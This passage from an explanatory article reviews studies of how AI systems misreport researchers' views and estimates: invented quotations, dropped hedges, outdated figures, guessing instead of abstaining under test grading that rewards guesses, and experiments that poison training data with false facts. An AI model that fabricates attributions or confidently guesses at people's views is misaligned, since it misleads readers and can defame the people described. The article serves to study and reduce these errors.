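The article's results evidently swap the response counts for Gemini and ChatGPT, though both rates stay at 40%. The results list ten responses for Gemini and 15 for ChatGPT, but the description of the method says that ChatGPT had only ten because it couldn't take all 300 documents. Hagar and colleagues found an average of 4 hallucinations per faulty response for Gemini, 1.5 for ChatGPT and 3 for NotebookLM. If Gemini had six faulty responses and ChatGPT four, the total is 24 + 6 + 6, or 36. With those two counts reversed, it is 31. The article puts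 five hallucinations, or 14% of the total, in the most serious class, and five is 14% of 36 but 16% of 31.

With only 40 responses, the rates are rough. The 95% interval for the 30% rate runs from about 18% to 45%, and the true uncertainty is larger because all the responses came from the same five requests. Hagar and colleagues say the study can't establish precise error rates.

The tools seldom invented people or numbers, although several hallucinations contained made-up quotations. More often, they added claims about a document's purpose or audience, or left out who held an opinion. For example, they presented a senator's remark at a hearing as an undisputed statement about TikTok's dangers, and repeated the concerns of someone quoted in a news article without attribution. Some responses hedged with phrases like "is seen as" without identifying who held the view.

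Hagar and colleagues call this attribution drift, and it would seriously distort a reported p(doom). Suppose a model has read an article about Hubinger's post and writes, "There is a more than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade." The number, event and period are correct, but Hubinger's personal estimate now reads like a measured probability. On the grading sheet, this fails on the person and counts as a lost hedge, since Hubinger wrote "I personally think". Attribution drift is more likely when a user asks how likely extinction is than when the user asks what Hubinger thinks, because the second question already names him. A test with only questions about named people would therefore miss most of it.

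The 30% figure covers every type of hallucination, so it can't be used as a rate for attribution drift. It also comes from mid-2025 tools and a single subject.

### Claims that lose their limits

The best measurements of lost hedges come from summaries of scientific papers. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, looking for conclusions broader than those in the originals. For example, a summary could leave out which patients a result applied to, change "the drug was effective" to "the drug is effective", or turn a finding into a recommendation.

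Most of the models broadened the conclusions. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases, while the Claude models mostly kept to the text. Peters and Chin-Yee also found that the odds of a broad generalization were almost five times as high in models' summaries as in summaries written by people, with a 95% interval of roughly three to eight times. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

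The models were nearly twice as likely to overgeneralize when told to avoid inaccuracies as when simply asked for a summary. Adding "be accurate" to a question about Christiano's views may therefore not get a model to restore the conditions he attached to them.

Changing "was" to "is" makes a result in a medical summary sound more general, and it makes an old view in a summary of someone's opinion sound current. For example, "in 2021 Carlsmith estimated about 5%" becomes "Carlsmith estimates about 5%". A model that tends to make this change would present outdated views as current even when the source document dated them correctly.

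The percentages are harder to apply to researchers' views. A scientific abstract usually has several limits that a summary could drop, such as the sample, the dose and the country, while Hubinger's two sentences have fewer. But a dropped limit does more harm in a short statement. A reader of a medical summary will usually assume that the study had a particular group of patients, but a reader of "Irving puts the risk of catastrophe at 50%" has no reason to suspect that he was assuming superintelligence.

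### News answers and invented quotations

The largest studies of assistants that search the web come from broadcasters. In February 2025 the BBC published a test of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on 100 questions about the news. Its journalists found significant problems in 51% of the answers. Of the quotations the assistants attributed to BBC articles, 13% were altered or didn't appear in the cited article.

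The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, repeated the exercise on a larger scale with the BBC and published it that October as *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31%. One in five answers had major accuracy errors, including invented details and outdated information. Some assistants named Francis as the current pope after his death. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing.

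The 13% is probably the most useful of these figures for a checker because it covers quotations that an assistant claimed to have found. It suggests that roughly one in eight needed correcting, even with a source attached. The rate may be higher for alignment researchers, who are often quoted from podcasts and long comment threads, where an assistant has no tidy article to copy from. It may be lower for current assistants, since the ones tested are now almost two years old. The 45% is less useful because it includes faults, such as missing context, that have nothing to do with what anyone said. The figure for outdated answers also has no direct equivalent for researchers' views, since a model can find plenty of recent pages about a new pope, but a researcher may announce a new median in a single forum comment.

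Experienced journalists have published invented quotations too. The publisher Mediahuis suspended Peter Vandermeersch, its "Journalism and Society fellow" and a former head of its Irish division, over what Columbia Journalism Review describes as the unchecked and inaccurate use of AI in his work. He had attributed made-up quotations to eight commentators, academics and journalists, supposedly from the magazine's issue on journalism in 2050. A reporter, van den Bos, couldn't find the quotations anywhere else.

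One of the eight wrote the magazine's account. The writer co-hosts a podcast that belongs to the same project, so a quotation from them about the future of journalism would have looked plausible to an editor. But they had not said it on the podcast or, as far as they could tell, anywhere else. An invented remark about AI risk, attributed to someone who often talks about AI risk, would be just as easy to believe. We can't estimate how often such errors happen from this one case, but it shows that even experienced professionals need to search for the quoted words. It took a reporter's search and at least one of the people quoted to expose the error.

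### Sounding like the person

When evidence of a researcher's views is missing, some people ask a model to answer as the researcher would. A 2023 experiment shows why a convincing answer can still be wrong. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser, with David Schwitzgebel, fine-tuned GPT-3 on the writings of Daniel Dennett, a philosopher known for his work on consciousness. They asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, and collected four answers from the model for each. Participants then tried to pick Dennett's answer from the five.

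Someone guessing at random would be right 20% of the time. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, well below the 80% the researchers had expected. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, and ordinary participants did little better than chance.

Participants in the experiment judged which of five answers was Dennett's, not whether the other four agreed with him, so the results don't show that the model reported his views correctly about half the time. An expert could reject a model's answer because of its style even if Dennett would have accepted every word, or choose one that sounded right but contradicted his books. Dennett himself said that he would have been happy to sign a few of the best machine answers and that a few others got his views wrong.

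The same problem would be worse with a probability. A model can learn a person's style and general outlook from thousands of pages, but a number may appear in only one sentence. A model trained on Christiano's posts might produce careful definitions, several overlapping outcomes and a joke about significant figures, then put the chance of an AI takeover at 35% instead of his 22%. Readers who know his writing well would probably be more inclined to believe the wrong number than readers who had never heard of him.

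## Why models make these errors, and what reduces them

An invented estimate and an outdated one can look the same in an answer, but they have different causes, so a remedy for one may not fix the other. For example, training a model to admit ignorance won't correct an old number that it has learned thoroughly, and searching the web won't restore a condition that the retrieved article left out. Experiments directly support some of the explanations below. Others are based on tests with birthdays, capital cities or EU law, so applying them to researchers' views is an inference.

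### Views that appear only once in the training data

In a 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues proved that a base model will get some facts wrong even if every sentence in its training data is true. A base model has finished pretraining but not the later training that turns it into a chatbot. The proof covers arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, that nobody could work out from a pattern. For these facts, the share of wrong answers is at least roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

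The argument relies on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a model learns from 100 podcast remarks, each giving one guest's p(doom). Ten famous guests made six remarks each, and 40 other guests made one each. The next remark from the same source may come from a guest who isn't in the sample. Turing's method estimates that probability as the share of remarks from guests who appear only once, which here is 40%. The model has read nothing about a new guest's p(doom), so if it gives a figure anyway, it will usually be wrong.

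The 40 guests with one remark each indicate how many similar guests the sample missed. They aren't necessarily the ones the model gets wrong, since it may have memorized their numbers perfectly. The calculation uses their share of the remarks (40 of 100), not their share of the guests (40 of 50).

The full result has three corrections. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

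Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears in no other example, w is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and N is the number of examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the gap between how often the model gives its more confident answers and how often those answers occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large gap could improve its training score just by scaling the probabilities of those answers up or down.

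If 300,000 of a million podcast remarks are each the only one on their question, s is 0.30. If the possible answers are the whole percentages from 0 to 100, each question has 100 wrong answers, and the second term is 0.02. The third is about 0.118. Subtracting both from s leaves 0.162, so a perfectly calibrated base model would get at least 16% wrong. With 10,000 remarks and the same s, the third term alone is 0.90, so the lower bound is below zero and the theorem doesn't imply any errors. People have probably made fewer than 10,000 podcast remarks about their p(doom), so the theorem helps to explain invented estimates but can't predict how common they are.

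Its assumptions also fit researchers' views only in part.

| Assumption | Fit with researchers' views |
|---|---|
| Right answers are random, and one person's answer gives no clue to another's | Poor. Many people say 10%, so some guesses will be right |
| Questions cover the same people, in the same proportions, as the training data | Partial. Errors should be rarer for Hinton and more common for Marks |
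| The training data has no errors and words each fact in only one way | Poor. Errors and varied wording should both make wrong answers more common |
| The model is well calibrated | Good for many base models, worse for chatbots |

The first assumption can make a noticeable difference. If all guests chose among five equally common figures, a guess would be right a fifth of the time, and the 40% in the first example would fall to 32%. On the last assumption, Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

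Kalai and Santosh Vempala had already published a simpler version of the argument, without questions or "I don't know" answers, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). They also showed that the minimum error rate can't be much higher in general, because a calibrated program could memorize its training data and make errors at close to this rate. A program can avoid errors entirely by looking up answers in a database and otherwise replying "I don't know", but it isn't calibrated in this sense, because it gives that reply far more often than the reply appears in the training text.

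Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this link. They trained very simple models on 10,000 statements about films, each with an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and varied the share of statements that appeared only once. As that share rose from none to all, false statements rose from about 0% to about 50% of the models' output. The effect was in the same direction when they fine-tuned four small language models on made-up biographies. The link is well supported for small models and simple facts. Extending it to researchers' views is an inference, although the finding that models identify famous authors' quotations more often is consistent with it.

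*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) concludes from the theory that simple counts of the training data can predict how often a well-calibrated model will make things up. A developer could make this prediction for statements about researchers, but an outside checker usually can't, because the companies behind the main chatbots don't publish their training data.

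Miao and Kearns also tried to reduce false statements by repeating 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training. This made one model overconfident about those biographies and cut its false statements by roughly 40%. The method is less promising for chatbots. The two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's systems, made more false statements after late repetition, and early repetition cut them by only 8–10%. The 40% reduction was also measured on text that the model wrote freely. Accuracy hardly changed when Miao and Kearns asked for a particular person's details, which is much closer to asking for Christiano's p(doom).

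### Why models guess instead of abstaining

A model should abstain when asked for a view it never learned. Common grading discourages this by giving one point for a correct answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 5% sure of Lifland's median gains 0.05 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues show that abstaining is never the best choice under such a rule, however likely the model rates each possible answer.

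They checked ten popular tests, in subjects from mathematics to software engineering, and found that nine grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, rates answers from 1 to 10, but a fair answer with invented details may still score higher than "I don't know". To fix this, they propose adding the penalty for wrong answers described earlier to the main tests, not only to special tests for made-up answers, because developers compete on the main tests.

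The survey establishes how these tests grade answers, but not that the grading makes models guess. The preprint argues that it does, without training two models under different grading rules and comparing them. The argument is plausible, since a company that picks the version with the best test scores will tend to pick one that guesses.

Telling a model not to guess may not stop it from guessing. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Newer models may do better.

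Software can use such disagreement to decide when to withhold a model's answer. It could ask for an estimate five times in separate conversations and display a number only if at least four answers match. This would screen out answers like the three different birthdays, but not an old estimate that the model had read on hundreds of pages.

### Old and simplified figures that outnumber their corrections

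A model that learns the version of an estimate it has read most often may learn an old or simplified one. People had a year to quote Carlsmith's 5% before he announced a higher figure. Short versions are also easier to quote than careful ones, since a headline has room for "50% chance of doom" but not for Christiano's definitions.

Experiments show that repetition can have this effect. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) continued training eight models on text that included false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country whose capital they changed. They trained matching copies on the true capitals. Afterwards, the models trained on false capitals preferred them in 95.8–100% of direct questions, although the true ones had presumably appeared many times in the pretraining data.

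The models used the false capitals much less consistently than they stated them. Tian and Rizoiu tested this with a game in which a program picks a country's capital from eight cards, using only the model's yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether the capital is one of four named cities. The program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with the truthfully trained copies. Some models gave the right capital when asked directly, but their yes-or-no answers still led the program towards the false one. Retraining on the truth corrected the direct answers but not the program's choices. A model that correctly answers "What is Carlsmith's estimate?" could therefore still rely on the 5% when it writes a briefing on AI risk, so a test should include both tasks.

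Tian and Rizoiu also used a real case that resembles a changed event. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, police in New South Wales reported legal action against 183 people, 24 of whom faced charges for allegedly lighting fires on purpose. Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested 183 arsonists. Of 36 answers from models trained on these posts, 15 said that police had made arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on unrelated text. The models often repeated the arson story even when they no longer gave the number. Similarly, a model trained on headlines like Chen's might omit the "10%" but still state that Coxon predicted human extinction by 2030. A grader who looks only for wrong numbers would miss this error.

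The evidence that frequency in the training text causes outdated answers is weaker. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested base models on 18 facts that change regularly, such as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics. The models gave the answer that was current at their training cutoff for only 4% of the prompts. They gave a real but older answer for 81% and an invalid one for 15%, and they never declined to answer. Older answers have had more time to accumulate in the training text, which would explain the pattern, but the test didn't measure how often each answer appeared there.

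Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, found that a model can give an old answer even though it has learned the new one. They tested four open base models on 8,746 changes of office, such as one chief executive replacing another. The models preferred the earlier holder in 53–54% of cases. In some of these cases, the model had also learned the later name, and beginning the question with a date ("As of 2024…") produced that name 61–81% of the time. For the same cases, copying the model's internal state at a single layer from a dated question into an undated one changed the answer 72–85% of the time. The team suspects that models favor the older fact because it appears more often in training, but tested this only indirectly.

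Adding a date is easy, but it won't fix most outdated answers. Hossain and colleagues could recover only 4–10% of the cases in which the model was able to produce the newer name at all. They also needed the right answers to find these cases, because their automatic detector did little better than chance. Adding the date to every question ("As of October 2026, what is Carlsmith's estimate?") is therefore worthwhile, but the reply still needs checking.

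A correction can also be missing from the training data. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, looked for official corrections to EU laws in a public dataset for training legal models. Of the 2,082 errors he could test, 1,989 (95.5%) remained uncorrected. He also found about 12,200 retracted papers in a dataset of scientific papers. For 79% of a sample of these, the dataset contained no mention of the retraction.

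He then asked five models 59 questions about serious errors that had been corrected, without giving them any documents. Most answers matched neither the erroneous version nor the corrected one. Of those that matched one, 45% matched the erroneous version. Only one of the 295 answers admitted ignorance, though the short prompt encouraged the models to answer.

In the next test, the most useful one for anyone building a search tool, Gracia showed the same models both versions side by side and asked which one applied. They chose the corrected text 53% of the time, and naming the law didn't help. The four larger models mostly picked whichever version came second. When he labelled each version with its date and marked one as the correction, those four chose the right one 99–100% of the time. The smallest model, Mistral 7B, did so 65% of the time.

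The labels made the task easy by identifying which version was the correction. The same AI model wrote the questions and graded the answers, and Gracia co-founded the company that makes the measuring tool he used. He doesn't claim that the wrong answers came from the datasets he searched, and a separate test for such a link found none. Still, the labels had such a large effect that these weaknesses are unlikely to explain all of it.

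This supports restricting a search to dated original statements and including the date in the answer. The search tool would store each statement with a short header, such as "Joseph Carlsmith, May 2022, replaces his estimate of April 2021". Researchers' blog posts are rarely labeled as clearly as EU corrections, so the checker has to write the header. A restricted collection has gaps, so when it contains nothing about a person, the model should report that it found no statement, not that the person never made one.

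Developers can also train the model on old and new facts together with their dates. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers while correcting for differences in style. On a test of facts that change over time, the method raised the score for old facts from 0.782 to 0.954 when the question named the period. The overall score was 0.982. The ordinary version of the method made the model worse overall, lowering its score to 0.738. A model trained with the style-corrected method on researchers' views could in principle give both of Carlsmith's estimates with the right dates, but the paper reports results only for simpler facts.

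### Conditions and names that summaries leave out

A summary has to omit something, and a sentence that has lost its condition still reads well, as with Irving's 50%.

Statements lose more detail each time a person or model summarizes an earlier summary. Suppose a statement specifies an event, a period and a condition, and each of these details has an 80% chance of surviving one retelling. After three retellings (an article, a headline and a model's answer), each detail has a 51% chance of surviving (0.8³). If the losses are independent, all three details survive only 13% of the time. The 80% figure is made up, but the example shows how a statement can lose important details even when each retelling is fairly careful.

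One remedy is to have the model fill in fixed fields before it writes a sentence. For Irving's post, they would look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Person | Geoffrey Irving, for himself |
| Date and place | October 2026, on X |
| Event | Catastrophe |
| Period | Not stated |
| Condition | Somebody creates artificial superintelligence |
| Number as stated | 50% |
| Warning | Reflects his personal uncertainty |

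The instructions have to allow "not stated" as an answer. Otherwise, when a source gives no time period for an estimate, a model that tends to guess may write "this century", and instructions meant to preserve hedges will produce invented details.

Two earlier results suggest that it is better to ask models for specific details than for accuracy in general. In one, telling models to avoid inaccuracies made them nearly twice as likely to overgeneralize scientific findings. In the other, models that had been given the author's name almost always included it when a prompt about a quotation asked for the author "if relevant". But these results come from different tasks and models, and neither involved events, periods or conditions, so it is still an inference that asking for the full set of fields would help.

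A checker can test it in an afternoon by taking about 50 original statements and having the same model summarize each one twice, once with the fields and once without. The checker counts the statements for which only one of the two summaries lost a condition. If the summary without fields was the faulty one 15 times and the summary with fields 4 times, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

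The other remedy is a short quotation with its source. Its main advantage is that a program can check whether the quoted words are on the cited page, which it can't do for a paraphrase. But a quotation that is too short can lose its meaning. A quotation of Hubinger's ">10%", for example, has to include the sentence before it.

### Searches that return the wrong text

A model that uses search can summarize a source faithfully and still misreport a researcher's views. The search may return a list that reduces each researcher's views to one percentage, a copy of an article with an incorrect headline, a passage that doesn't identify the speaker, or an old page.

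Search also doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search finds nothing useful, a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards a guess.

Retrieved text can conflict with what a model learned in training, and the model may follow either. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which researchers gave models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and checked which capital the models then named. The more often the country appeared in the training data, the more likely a model was to give the capital it had memorized. Those models were small and are now old. If the pattern holds for current models, a model could report a famous researcher's old estimate even when the search finds the new one. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) is about the opposite failure, in which an outdated document overrides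 a correct answer. Gracia's results suggest that putting the date on every passage should help with both.

When a tool cuts documents into pieces, it separates passages from their speakers' names and from the conditions attached to them. If it cuts a recording every 40 seconds and a guest qualifies her estimate 20 seconds after giving it, a cut will separate the two half the time. Pieces that last 60 seconds and start every 40 overlap enough that any 20-second stretch is complete in at least one of them. But the piece containing Alexander's 20% would still lack his explanation of what it covered, which came several paragraphs later. A safer design uses small pieces to find the right place and then gives the model the whole exchange, from the question to the next change of subject.

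Each piece of a transcript also needs the speaker's name in its text. If the transcript prints the name only when the speaker changes, a cut in the middle of a long turn leaves the next piece without a name. Repeating the name makes a model less likely to attribute the host's estimate to a guest, as happened with Pichai. This recommendation rests more on design reasoning than on evidence, and it works only if someone has checked the speaker labels.

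A search tool can follow the links in lists and reposts without passing the numbers quoted there to the model. For a well-known researcher, it can first search their own blog, forum profile and checked transcripts, and search the open web only if it finds nothing there.

None of this replaces checking the citations. In the BBC's test, 13% of the quotations that assistants attributed to BBC articles were altered or missing from the cited page. If that rate applied to an answer with three quotations, and the errors were independent, the answer would have a 34% chance of containing at least one bad quotation. A checker can go through each citation in this order:

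1. Are the quoted words on the page?
2. Did the named person say or write them?
3. Do the event, the period and the conditions match the claim?
4. Has the person said anything newer?

A program can do the first check. The second catches cases like Chen's headline, which does contain the words an answer might quote from it. The last is necessary because an outdated source can still support the claim that cites it. Gracia makes this point about EU laws, where a reader who compares a wrong answer with the law as first published will find the same error there. Similarly, someone who checks "Carlsmith estimates 5%" against his report will find that outdated figure in it.

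### What a misreported person can do

The quickest step is to publish a dated statement. Ines Tolland, the made-up researcher, could write: "15 November 2026. Ines Tolland puts the chance of an AI takeover this century at 5 to 15% if governments do nothing. This is very rough. It replaces the 30% she gave on a podcast in 2023. She has not published a timeline." The statement is short enough for a search tool to return whole, and it uses her name instead of "I" so that the name stays with the number. The last sentence gives a model something to cite when somebody asks for her timeline.

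She should also add a link to the new statement, above the old number, on every old page she controls. People may still miss it, as newspapers reported Christiano's podcast numbers without his careful post, which was then six days old. Gracia's experiment suggests that a dated statement will help a model that retrieves it, but a closed-book model can learn of it only through later training.

The next step is to ask for corrections, starting with the web pages that models retrieve, such as lists and news articles, because one corrected page can improve the answers of several search-assisted models. A complaint to the company behind a model should include the question, the full answer, the date, the model version and the original statement. The company may not be able to do much. In a dispute over a wrong birth date, OpenAI said it could block the information on certain prompts but couldn't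 change it, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT reportedly accused innocent man of murdering his children*. For a researcher, blocking might be worse than the error, since it could also hide her real views.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate (Article 5(1)(d)) and gives people the right to have wrong data about them corrected (Article 16). The privacy group noyb has cited these rules in two complaints against OpenAI.

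The first complaint concerned the birth date. In *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it*, noyb asked Austria's data protection authority to investigate how OpenAI ensures that personal data in its models is accurate. The complaint didn't name the public figure behind it, but Fortune's *meta archnemesis turns his attention to openai hallucinations* (2024) reports that the privacy campaigner Max Schrems confirmed it was him. He also objected that OpenAI hadn't disclosed where the false date came from.

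In the second, much more serious case, ChatGPT told Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had asked what it knew about him, that he had murdered two of his children and received a 21-year sentence. The invented story included his real home town and the right number of children. noyb asked Norway's authority to order OpenAI to delete the output, adjust the model and pay a fine. According to TRT World's *ChatGPT cooks up 'horror story', faces complaint*, ChatGPT stopped calling him a murderer after it began to search the web, but noyb maintains that the false information is still in the system. His case is an example of search correcting what a user sees without necessarily correcting the model.

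Both complaints are now with Ireland's Data Protection Commission because OpenAI has its main European establishment in Ireland. The dates come from noyb's case pages, including *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

| | Birth date | False murder story |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 29 April 2024, in Austria | 20 March 2025, in Norway |
| In Ireland | With a complaint-handling unit since January 2025 | Irish regulator in the lead by June 2025 |
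| Latest known status | Pending in December 2025 | Pending on 24 November 2026 |

Neither complaint has therefore produced a known ruling on whether a company must correct what its model says about a person. In October 2026, Jansen and his co-author Per Meyerdierks raised the prior question of whether an invented statement about a real person counts as personal data at all, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*. According to the article's summary, that depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. A false p(doom) looks factual, so a misreported researcher would seem to have a fairly good case on that test.

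On 18 March 2026, the Court of Rome annulled the Italian regulator's decision to fine OpenAI €15 million for several GDPR violations, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*. In July, however, the European Data Protection Board made it easier for groups like noyb to act for individuals. Belgium's regulator had dismissed a complaint on the grounds that noyb, not the person it represented, was driving it, and the board overturned the dismissal, according to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB Decision Opens Floodgates to Activist Driven Complaints*. The case was about a cookie banner, but the decision could also help a researcher who doesn't want to handle a complaint alone.

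Complaints are too slow to keep a model's account of a changing view up to date. The Norwegian complaint had been open for 20 months by November 2026, and Kokotajlo revised his forecast at least five times in that period.
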